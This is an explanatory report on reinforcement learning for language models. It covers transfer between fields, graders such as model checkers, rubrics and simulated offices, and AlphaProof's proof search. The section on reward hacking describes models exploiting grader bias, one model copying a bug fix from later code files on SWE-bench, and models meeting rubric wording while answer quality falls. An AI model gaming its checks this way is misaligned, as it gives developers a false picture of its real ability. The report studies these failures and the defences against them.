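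According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining growth, a factor of about 1.8, could come from faster memory or better software for running models. Providers can pass on such savings without training a better model.

The measured decline in cost may also overstate the real one. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and that very small models may never make good general agents. The cost of running the best models, by contrast, rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. On the science test, about half the progress coincided with higher spending per question.

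### Why a loop can stall

A training loop can run out of useful problems. Khatri and colleagues trained on the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems several times over. As the model improves, more of these problems become too easy for it to learn from. Removing those it already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling on performance but didn't add harder ones.

The model can also lose variety. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning cut the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, which leaves fewer for the next round to choose from. Making the output more random does not fully fix this. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model until its output was as varied as the original model's, it still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts.

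Scores sometimes level off because of an engineering fault, even though the model could still learn more. Khatri and colleagues used one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and small rounding differences led the two programs to compute slightly different probabilities for the same answers. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the estimated ceiling on scores from 52% to 61%.

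Self-teaching can make a model worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested OPSD on five models that already reasoned at length and found that it made their long reasoning worse. Thinking Machines Lab found that even training Qwen3-32B on its own unselected answers made it worse at following instructions. Such training should change nothing on average, but each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample, and the errors build up.

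Some reasoning may be impossible to compress much further. Hard tasks often need many steps in sequence, and Epoch AI sees little sign that more reinforcement learning lets models do more of those steps per token. Models are getting better at answering without written reasoning, but that improvement doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning, and it may require larger models, whose tokens cost more.

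## Does training on checkable problems improve other work?

Training on checkable problems often improves closely related work. For example, training on mathematics tends to make language models better at programming. There is much less evidence that it makes them better at law, medicine or finance. Some of the apparent gains in those fields probably come from models making better use of knowledge they already had.

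Near transfer is improvement on tasks that need much the same methods as the training problems, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that need different ones. Most paid work has no exact checker, so training on mathematics and programming could improve performance on such work only through far transfer.

### From mathematics to law

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small reasoning model, the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one field: mathematics, programming, or "knowledge-intensive" questions from other subjects. All three used GRPO with the same settings and right-or-wrong rewards. The researchers removed any overlap between the training problems and the test questions, then gave every copy the same 16 tests. The scores on seven of these tests, in per cent, are below.

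| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on programming | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (simple programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
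| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics. It also improved at programming, but its average score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. Training on programming improved mathematics scores less consistently. None of the copies made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own field. Law scores hardly changed with any type of training, and finance scores fell in all three cases, even after training on knowledge questions.

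Hu and colleagues think gains carry over when two fields require similar reasoning. To measure this, they had one model solve a sample of the test problems and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of fields using

Σ (p − q) log(p / q),

where p and q are the shares of one type of step in the two fields. Identical mixes score zero. Mathematics and programming scored 0.18, mathematics and knowledge questions 0.29, and programming and knowledge questions 0.69. This fits the transfer from mathematics to programming. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge questions improved mathematics while training on mathematics did not improve the knowledge tests.

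The paper also compares 18 published models with the models their developers started from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Only ten of the 18 models improved in their own fields, and excluding two models from a single family turns the average gain there into a loss of 0.2 points. One model's score on TabFact, a true-or-false test, fell from 64% to 7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the answers. Hu and colleagues also limited answers to about 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off models that had learned to reason for longer.

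### New skill, or better use of an old one?

*Where and What to Reward?* reports training runs that started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 prompts, either competition mathematics or ordinary chat requests. The checker was either an exact comparison with the known answer or a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a whole response without seeing the right answer.

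| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, exact checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although its problems included almost no programming. Chat training raised the programming score just as much, and it improved mathematics about as much as practising mathematics did. Since such different problems produced about the same gains, the model is probably learning to apply what it picked up in pretraining, rather than learning new mathematics from any of them. With only 1,000 chat prompts, the model reached 76.4% in mathematics and 83.5% in programming.

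The improvement is still real, because faulty reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare even before training. Practising mathematics also kept a small advantage over chat training on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, with a score of 14.3% compared with 11.7%.

Transfer to conversation was much weaker. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two responses is better, the model trained on mathematics scored less than half as high as the one trained on chat. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, all with known answers, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3%. A second judge gave much lower scores overall but ranked the models in the same order.

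Unused ability may also explain the most striking result in *Breaking Barriers*. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, its score on the medical test MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems teach no medicine, so the model must already have had the information to answer many of the questions but failed to give the answers in a usable form.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the measured improvement depended heavily on the test. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B for finding counterexamples that a program could check, and its score rose from 13% to 65% on MATH-500 but only from 83% to 88% on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is the better measure of improved reasoning because the model already put its answers in the right format on that test. Training the model to imitate examples left its GSM8K score at 82%, so the gain came from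 reinforcement learning.

### From board games to mathematics

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* tests transfer between less similar tasks, using material from methods related to AlphaZero. The researchers trained programs by self-play on Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. The programs are related to MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of moves instead of relying on the rules during search.

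Before each move, a program ran 50 simulations. The researchers turned the result into a short written explanation that gave the chosen move. When the search supported a comparison, the explanation also gave an alternative and described what each move would lead to. The researchers checked every line of play by replaying it in the game. They then used OPSD, in which the teacher received the explanation and the student received only the position. In about 80% of the 15,600 examples, the task was to choose a move. The rest were questions about the board, such as which moves were legal. None of the examples contained mathematics problems.

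After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of its matches in unfamiliar board games, up from 15%. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%.

To test whether the search mattered, the researchers repeated the training with moves chosen by a simple rule-based program. The table gives the average mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Before training | Moves from fixed rules | Moves from search |
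|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 9.8 of the 12.5 points without any search. The remaining 2.7 points could be chance, because the researchers used a single random seed. Search made almost no difference in the other models, and Llama did not improve at all. The teacher also had its thinking mode on while the student's was off, so the student may have copied some of the teacher's general reasoning habits, apart from anything it learned from the games.

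Other researchers' tests of the same untrained model suggest that much of the gain was ability it already had. In this study, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 56.4% on MATH-500 before training and 74.0% afterwards, but in *Where and What to Reward?* it scored 71.6% with no training. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, the game-trained model scored 35.1%, below the untrained model's 38.7% in the other study. The two studies used different prompts and settings, which can evidently change a score as much as the training did. The gain on AIME is harder to dismiss, because scores doubled from about 6% to 12.5%, compared with 7.7% for the untrained model in the other study, which also included a later year's problems.

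Training on more varied games helped. When the researchers used 50 sets of rules, made by altering details of five games, the average mathematics score reached 39.2% with the same number of training steps. Search brought about the same improvement.

When the model copied the written explanations directly, its share of legal moves in unfamiliar games fell from 65% to 35%. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) had a similar problem with chess in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on example data and then by reinforcement learning, with a chess engine as the checker. Written accounts of an engine's search were among the least useful examples. These accounts consisted largely of stock phrases, and a small test model trained on them could predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 24% for examples that listed the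 best sequence of moves.

The chess study also shows that a model can improve even if its written reasoning isn't the cause. One version first learned to name the best move immediately, and another to write out the best line of four to six moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Both became strong, but after reinforcement learning the best-move version often wrote reasoning that did not match the move it chose. The best-line version usually wrote reasoning that matched its move, and it also did better on chess tasks left out of reinforcement learning. Reasoning that doesn't determine the answer seems unlikely to help in another field, though Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested only chess.

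Even within chess, transfer had limits. The training positions came mainly from the middle and end of games, and the finished model played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. The researchers suspect that its training included too few openings.

### When the model starts out too weak

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions studied transfer within a single subject, causal reasoning, in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They used three types of question. An association question might ask how likely a fire is, given that the alarm is ringing. An intervention question might ask how likely a fire is if someone sets off the alarm by hand. A counterfactual question might ask whether people who left the building when the alarm rang would have left if it had stayed silent.

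The actual questions used ten abstract variables and supplied every probability needed, so answering them required no outside facts. Lu and colleagues trained models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one type of question and tested them on all three types. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, which taught the model to give the known answer directly.

In models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning transferred better to the other types of question than supervised training did. The models trained with reinforcement learning learned to deal with one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one enormous sum, and they made fewer errors in probability. Some of this advantage came from reasoning before answering, which the supervised models didn't do. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned first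 did better, even without additional training, than the same model trained to answer directly.

Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to work through the calculations but rarely reached the right answer. Afterwards, it usually skipped them and guessed. Reinforcement learning failed on counterfactual questions at every model size, and supervised training worked better when the models practised on those questions. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a method that a model never tries, and none of the models the researchers examined tried the standard method for these questions, before or after training. Hints about it in the prompt barely helped.

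This may be why transfer works better in some fields than in others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science to how common such material is in pretraining data. Abstract logic, which is rarer there, benefits little from training in other fields. Training on harder problems can also cause accuracy to collapse on easier, closely related ones, according to the survey.

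### A simulated computer shop

Office work often requires agents, models that complete tasks in many steps using tools such as databases and email. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test such agents on tasks like those in training. Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, went further with a simulated online shop for computer parts. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe the shop's customer-support department, which has more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. A typical task is to decide whether a customer can have a refund, given the purchase date, the returns policy and the product's condition.

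The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. A language model graded each attempt against a checklist written by experts, and the reward was the share of items the attempt satisfied.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 new tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
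| Toolathlon (varied tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (using several tools at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |

Toolathlon's tasks include grading coursework and managing cloud software, which have little to do with computer parts. But they require many of the same skills, such as looking up records in the right order and applying every condition, so the gain shows transfer to distant subjects that call for similar methods.

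Much of the gain was in reliability. The researchers ran all 108 Toolathlon tasks three times. The number solved every time rose from 10 to 19, while the number solved at least once rose from 32 to 38. The trained model also took 19% more turns per task, so it might not keep the whole gain at a fixed inference budget.

Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of their tasks, but they did not train on a simpler environment for comparison. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) offers some independent support. In its experiments, agents coped better with unfamiliar environments when researchers had added small amounts of irrelevant information to what the agents saw during training. Corecraft's records contain similar clutter, including conflicting timestamps and incomplete entries. However, Surge AI has a commercial interest in the Corecraft result and did not test whether the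 training helped with work that involves no tools, such as legal analysis.

### Why small open models may mislead

Small models can make transfer to distant subjects look weaker than it is. Before the training, Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing on medical questions. Better reasoning could hardly help a model that lacks the medical facts.

Larger models in the same paper avoid this problem and still show little far transfer. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% in medicine before training on programming and 79.1% afterwards. In law, it went from 81.9% to 82.1%. The model had the relevant knowledge, but programming practice barely improved its use of it, as we would expect if only the recipe transfers.

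Results from small models can also overstate transfer. An untrained model may do badly because it stops too early or puts its answer in the wrong place, and almost any training can fix this. Frontier models have already had extensive reinforcement learning, so they probably have most of these gains already. Qwen3-8B shows the difference within a single model. Board-game training raised its average mathematics score by 3.1 points with thinking off, but by only 0.1 with thinking on.

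It isn't clear how transfer changes with model size. Lu and colleagues found that the disadvantage of training on a different type of question generally shrank as models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found no such benefit, but some of their comparisons between small and large models also changed the starting model. Corecraft used a far larger model and found consistent gains, but only on tests of tool use.

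Frontier companies also train on many fields at once and rarely disclose which ones. If a new model improves at both mathematics and contract review, outsiders can't tell whether one skill helped the other or the company trained the model on both. A company could find out by leaving law out of a frontier model's reinforcement learning and testing it on legal work, but it would risk releasing a worse product in a valuable market.

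## What can replace a game's final score when no automatic check exists?

Training a model on mathematics does little to improve its legal or medical work, so developers who want a better legal model probably have to train it on legal tasks. This training requires a checker that is cheap and fast enough to judge millions of attempts.

When no exact check exists, a language model can compare each answer with an expert's or grade it against a checklist. Companies also build simulated offices where a program can inspect the finished work.

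### From the rules of Go to a court's ruling

The table ranks checkers roughly by how well they suit this kind of training.

| Checker | Main source of error | Cost per verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | None | Almost nothing | Under a second |
| Proof checker | The formal statement may not say what people meant | Little computation | Seconds to minutes |
| Software tests | Faults that the tests don't cover | Little computation | Seconds to hours |
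| Model with an expert's answer | Unusual wording | Up to a few cents | Seconds |
| Model with a checklist | Anything the checklist leaves out | A few cents | Seconds |
| Human expert | Experts disagree and get tired | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Hours to days |
| Sales | Luck, prices, competitors | Real customers | Days to months |
| Patients' health, court rulings | Luck, and everything else that affects the case | Possible harm to real people | Months to years |

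Human experts are too expensive for most of this work. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million verdicts, which would cost $265 million at $50 each.

Sales and patients' health come last even though they are what people actually care about. The trouble is that a single outcome says little about the quality of the work. Suppose one sales email persuades 2.0% of customers to buy and a better one persuades 2.4%. By a standard rule of thumb, a company needs about

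16 × p(1 − p) / d²

customers per email to detect the difference reliably, where p is the average success rate and d is the difference. That comes to about 21,500 customers for each version, just to learn which of two emails is better.

Long delays limit the number of rounds, so if each verdict takes six months, the loop can run only twice a year. Dwarkesh Patel gives an extreme example in *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 episode of his Dwarkesh Podcast. Évariste Galois's work in the 19th century led to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, but the academy rejected his papers. Sanderson, who created the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, says it took about a hundred years for mathematicians to agree on the idea's value. A loop that relied on the experts of Galois's time would have discouraged his work.

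### Comparing answers with an expert's

If the reference answer is "heart attack" and a model writes "myocardial infarction", a program that matches text will mark it wrong. A language model grading the answer can recognise that the two terms mean the same thing.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested such a checker on college exam questions from 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to answer in its own words. The checker read the question, the last line of the model's response and the expert's answer, then output 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The researchers used its confidence as the reward:

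P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)).

A checker that gives "1" a probability of 70% and "0" a probability of 30% therefore pays a reward of 0.7.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.0% of the questions correctly. Training with text matching raised this to 24.2%. Training with the model checker instead raised it to 27.3% with yes-or-no rewards and 31.2% with confidence-based rewards. The confidence-based score was 6 to 8 points higher than the text-matching score in all four subject areas, which were science, social science, the humanities and applied subjects.

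Text matching did worse as training went on. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of training questions.

| Training questions | Text matching | Model checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 80,000 | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

This is probably because text matching penalises correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and more training means more of these penalties. An earlier version of the paper, *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025), found that only 45.4% of the reference answers across subjects were single numbers or expressions that a rule can check fairly easily. Even in school mathematics the share was only 60.3%, and the score under text matching eventually fell there too, from 63.1% with 60,000 questions to 51.7% with 100,000.

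A model that checks answers badly can be worse than text matching. When the researchers used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the checker, the score of the model in training fell below its starting point, to 10.9% with one training algorithm and 0.3% with another. The small checker tended to score correct answers too low. After it was trained on 160,000 judgments from a model ten times larger, it worked about as well as the larger model.

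The larger model also graded the final test, which may bias the results toward a checker trained to agree with it. On separate benchmarks, the checker's advantage over text matching shrank to 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points on general questions. But the grading seems sound, because the larger model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, and both agreed strongly with people's on a sample of 500 answers.

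These results count against the strictest form of the closed-domain hypothesis, because the recipe worked in law and economics with a checker that makes mistakes. But every question had a known answer, typically about four words long, and a legal memo has no such answer to compare with. *RLPR* removes the separate checker by rewarding reasoning that raises the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, but it still needs that answer.

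### Grading against a checklist

Teachers often mark essays with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 items on average. It labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model, the grader, then decided which items a response satisfied. The reward is

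Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented responses. The first recommends the full 780 units. The second gives the safe dose and explains why, but shows no calculation.

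| Item | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the blood values call for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
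| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3** | **0.32** | **0.49** |

The safe response scores higher, but the dangerous one still earns a third of the marks. A lenient grader that also gave credit for the dangerous response's calculation would raise its score to 0.45. GRPO compares each attempt only with the model's other attempts at the same question, so if those score below 0.32, training will make the dangerous answer more likely.

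Gunjal and colleagues also showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten, which worked better than adding up the weights. The next table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-7B by their results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten, no guidance | 23.9% |
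| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over unguided grading came from giving the grader a reference answer. Turning that answer into a rubric added about 4 points. Models that could see a good answer wrote rubrics about as well as doctors did, which makes the method much cheaper. In another comparison, removing the importance labels from the rubric raised the score slightly. Removing the items that warn against mistakes left it unchanged, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to include.

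GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in training and also in the main comparison's test, so some of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so its results don't depend on a grading model. On that test, rubric-based training beat training on scores given without a rubric by 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

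### Simulated offices

A rubric can judge a written answer, but much office work consists of actions such as updating records and sending invoices. To practise these, an agent needs software to use and a way to check what it did. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the actions an agent can take and the files and software those actions affect. Each task has an instruction and a grader. For example, an agent working in a copy of Excel might be told to summarise revenue by region, and the grader would compare its table with a correct one.

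Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, describes a more demanding example from a start-up that simulates financial work. The agent has to mark up changes to a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms change, so it must find the latest instructions and leave everything else unchanged. In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%. Agents often relied on outdated information or left out required changes.

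Other start-ups cover other professions. Plato pays people to recreate their own jobs in customer support, accounting and human resources, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round* (Shao, 2026) reports that Alterra turns doctors' assessments of simulated cases into rewards. Alterra's founder says that models don't know when to leave a patient alone. Older data companies such as Surge AI, which built Corecraft, also sell environments, and AI companies build some of their own.

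A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money on computation than it saves on the purchase price.

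At these prices, covering one occupation would cost roughly $3.7 million, which includes a $300,000 replica, 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each (Corecraft used 1,000 for training) and the computation to train on them. Covering 500 occupations would cost about $1.9 billion, a tenth of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026. Leading AI companies could afford this, so the price of environments alone won't keep the recipe confined to a few fields, as Hanson's view would suggest.

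Skilled labour may be a tighter limit. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One interviewee would drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, and Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful.

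### When a third of the accepted answers are wrong

The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Even before a model does this, the checker accepts some wrong answers. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of them plus 5% of the other 900, then 45 of the 145 accepted answers, or about 31%, are wrong.

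Training can then make this much worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as

true quality + bias + noise.

Random errors in a grader's scores mostly cancel out over many attempts, but bias shifts scores in the same direction every time. A grader may favour long answers, flattery, or assurances that the answer is correct. A model can raise its score by learning to produce these, whether or not its work improves.

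Suppose all 45 wrong answers got through using the same trick. Training could reinforce the trick faster than right answers, because the trick works on every question, while a right answer to one question may not help much with the next. In the table below, each round doubles the weight of right answers and quadruples the weight of the trick, relative to other wrong answers.

| Round | Accepted by the checker | Actually right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
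|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% | 10.0% | 31% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 20.3% | 64% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 17.6% | 78% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 11.4% | 88% |

The model peaks at 20.3% and ends up barely better than it began, but a developer who watched only the checker's results would see a huge improvement.

Barber and Denain point to a real case on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair bugs in existing software. The project's files included later versions of the code that contained the repair, and a model looked at them. Software tests can't detect this, because a copied repair works.

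Models also exploit rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2026 findings that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers falls. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from a different family to grade the same responses every 20 training steps. A lenient training grader would give consistently higher marks than the stronger one, but if its marks rise while the stronger grader's fall, the model being trained is probably exploiting it.

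The stronger grader can be wrong too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models and counts an item as satisfied only if all three agree. Each model matches human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders match one another. The panel can therefore expose crude tricks, but it can still make the same errors as people.

Developers have several partial defences. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of rubric items at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Plato checks how an agent reached its result, including whether it followed the rules. The developers of the open model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gave no reward to responses with invented citations. They also trained their grader with a second checker that penalised it for preferring the right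 response for bad reasons.

### Work that can't be replayed

Patel argues in the Sanderson conversation that to learn a task quickly, AI needs both a way to check the result and "grindability", the ability to practise the task over and over under the same conditions. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered a package, but AI has been slow to learn to use websites, which Patel attributes to a lack of grindability. Amazon would block anyone who ran a thousand copies of the same purchase, and building replicas of every website takes a lot of work.

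Programming tasks are easy to repeat. A developer can copy a project a thousand times and have the model attempt the same change in each copy. Every attempt starts from the same place, so differences in the results must come from what the model did. Starting a business or trading shares for a day can't be repeated this way, because the market will have changed by the next attempt. Patel, who works outside the AI companies, calls this a naive theory, but it matches how GRPO trains a model, by comparing its attempts at the same question.

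The usual reply is that tasks don't divide neatly into checkable and uncheckable ones. Gunjal and colleagues show that an exact check is a rubric with a single item, so developers can move gradually from exact answers towards professional judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone. Patel offers some support too, noting that coding agents increasingly write clean code as well as code that works, and suspecting that model graders are responsible.

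Sanderson thinks models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but not a good student essay from something people would choose to read. If so, using a model as the grader would train a model that writes poorly to a competent standard, but then progress would stall or the grader would start to reward the wrong things. A capability jump at the frontier requires a grader that can recognise work better than the model's current best.

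Even with better graders, an agent would also need a way to attempt the same task many times. Simulated offices allow this for work whose consequences depend mainly on software, such as processing a refund, because a developer can reset the records and start again. Negotiating with an investor is harder to simulate because the investor's reaction is part of the task. The developer would probably have to use another language model to play the investor, and the agent might learn only what persuades that model.

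## Has rapid progress of this kind reached mathematics and software?

Rapid progress has reached mathematics. In July 2024, the best AI systems only just earned a silver-medal score in a competition for school pupils. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Progress in software has also been fast, but it is harder to measure. The early results clearly came from a distillation loop like AlphaZero's, but companies have published little about how they trained the later systems, so it is unclear whether those results did too.

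### Algorithms as games

DeepMind first took AlphaZero's method beyond board games by turning the search for faster algorithms into a game. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. Each move added one multiplication and took a point off the score, so the shortest game scored highest. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications instead of 49. AlphaDev (2023) built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and its reward depended on whether the routine worked and how fast it ran.

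Both games have exact rules and an exact score, but each covers only one narrow kind of problem. Mathematical proof is much broader. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind turned proof into a game with AlphaProof.

### Proof steps as moves

In AlphaProof, a position is an unfinished proof in Lean, consisting of what is known and what remains to be proved. A move is a "tactic", a short command that carries out one logical step. For example, a tactic can split the goal "Q and P" into proving Q and proving P. Lean either carries out the tactic, which produces a new position, or rejects it. The game ends when nothing remains to be proved. Lean therefore determines both which moves are legal and whether the proof has succeeded.

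Every tactic costs a point. The network therefore learns to estimate how many steps are left, and the search converts that estimate into

Q = γ^(steps left − 1),

where γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, a position one step from the end would score 1, one three steps away 0.81, and one ten steps away 0.39. The search then chooses moves with almost the same formula as AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic, or proof step, the way a Go program lists every legal move, because a tactic can be almost any line of text. Its network instead generates a handful, and Lean discards those that fail. The search merges tactics that lead to the same position and adds more at positions it visits often. AlphaProof avoids the huge number of branches that held back DeepSeek's tree search because Lean filters the tactics and each one is a complete logical step.

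AlphaProof also needed a source of problems of the right difficulty, which self-play provides in games through an evenly matched opponent. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. A scheduling program favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days of computation, compared with 80,000 for the training loop.

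AlphaGo Zero started from random settings, whereas AlphaProof started from a model already trained on a large amount of code and mathematics, and on about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people.

The training loop made AlphaProof stronger and more efficient. With search fixed at 4,000 simulations per problem, it solved more and more unfamiliar problems as training went on. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a level early versions could not reach even with far more search. AlphaProof therefore passes the fixed-budget test, unlike many reasoning models.

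### Training on one problem for days

When search wasn't enough to solve a problem, AlphaProof repeated its whole training loop on that problem alone. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could solve the original. The table gives its results on past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition.

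| Method | Computation per problem | Relative to first row | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 1 | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 360 | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 36,000 | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 360,000 | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in computation added four to five percentage points. Here, training is itself a form of amplification.

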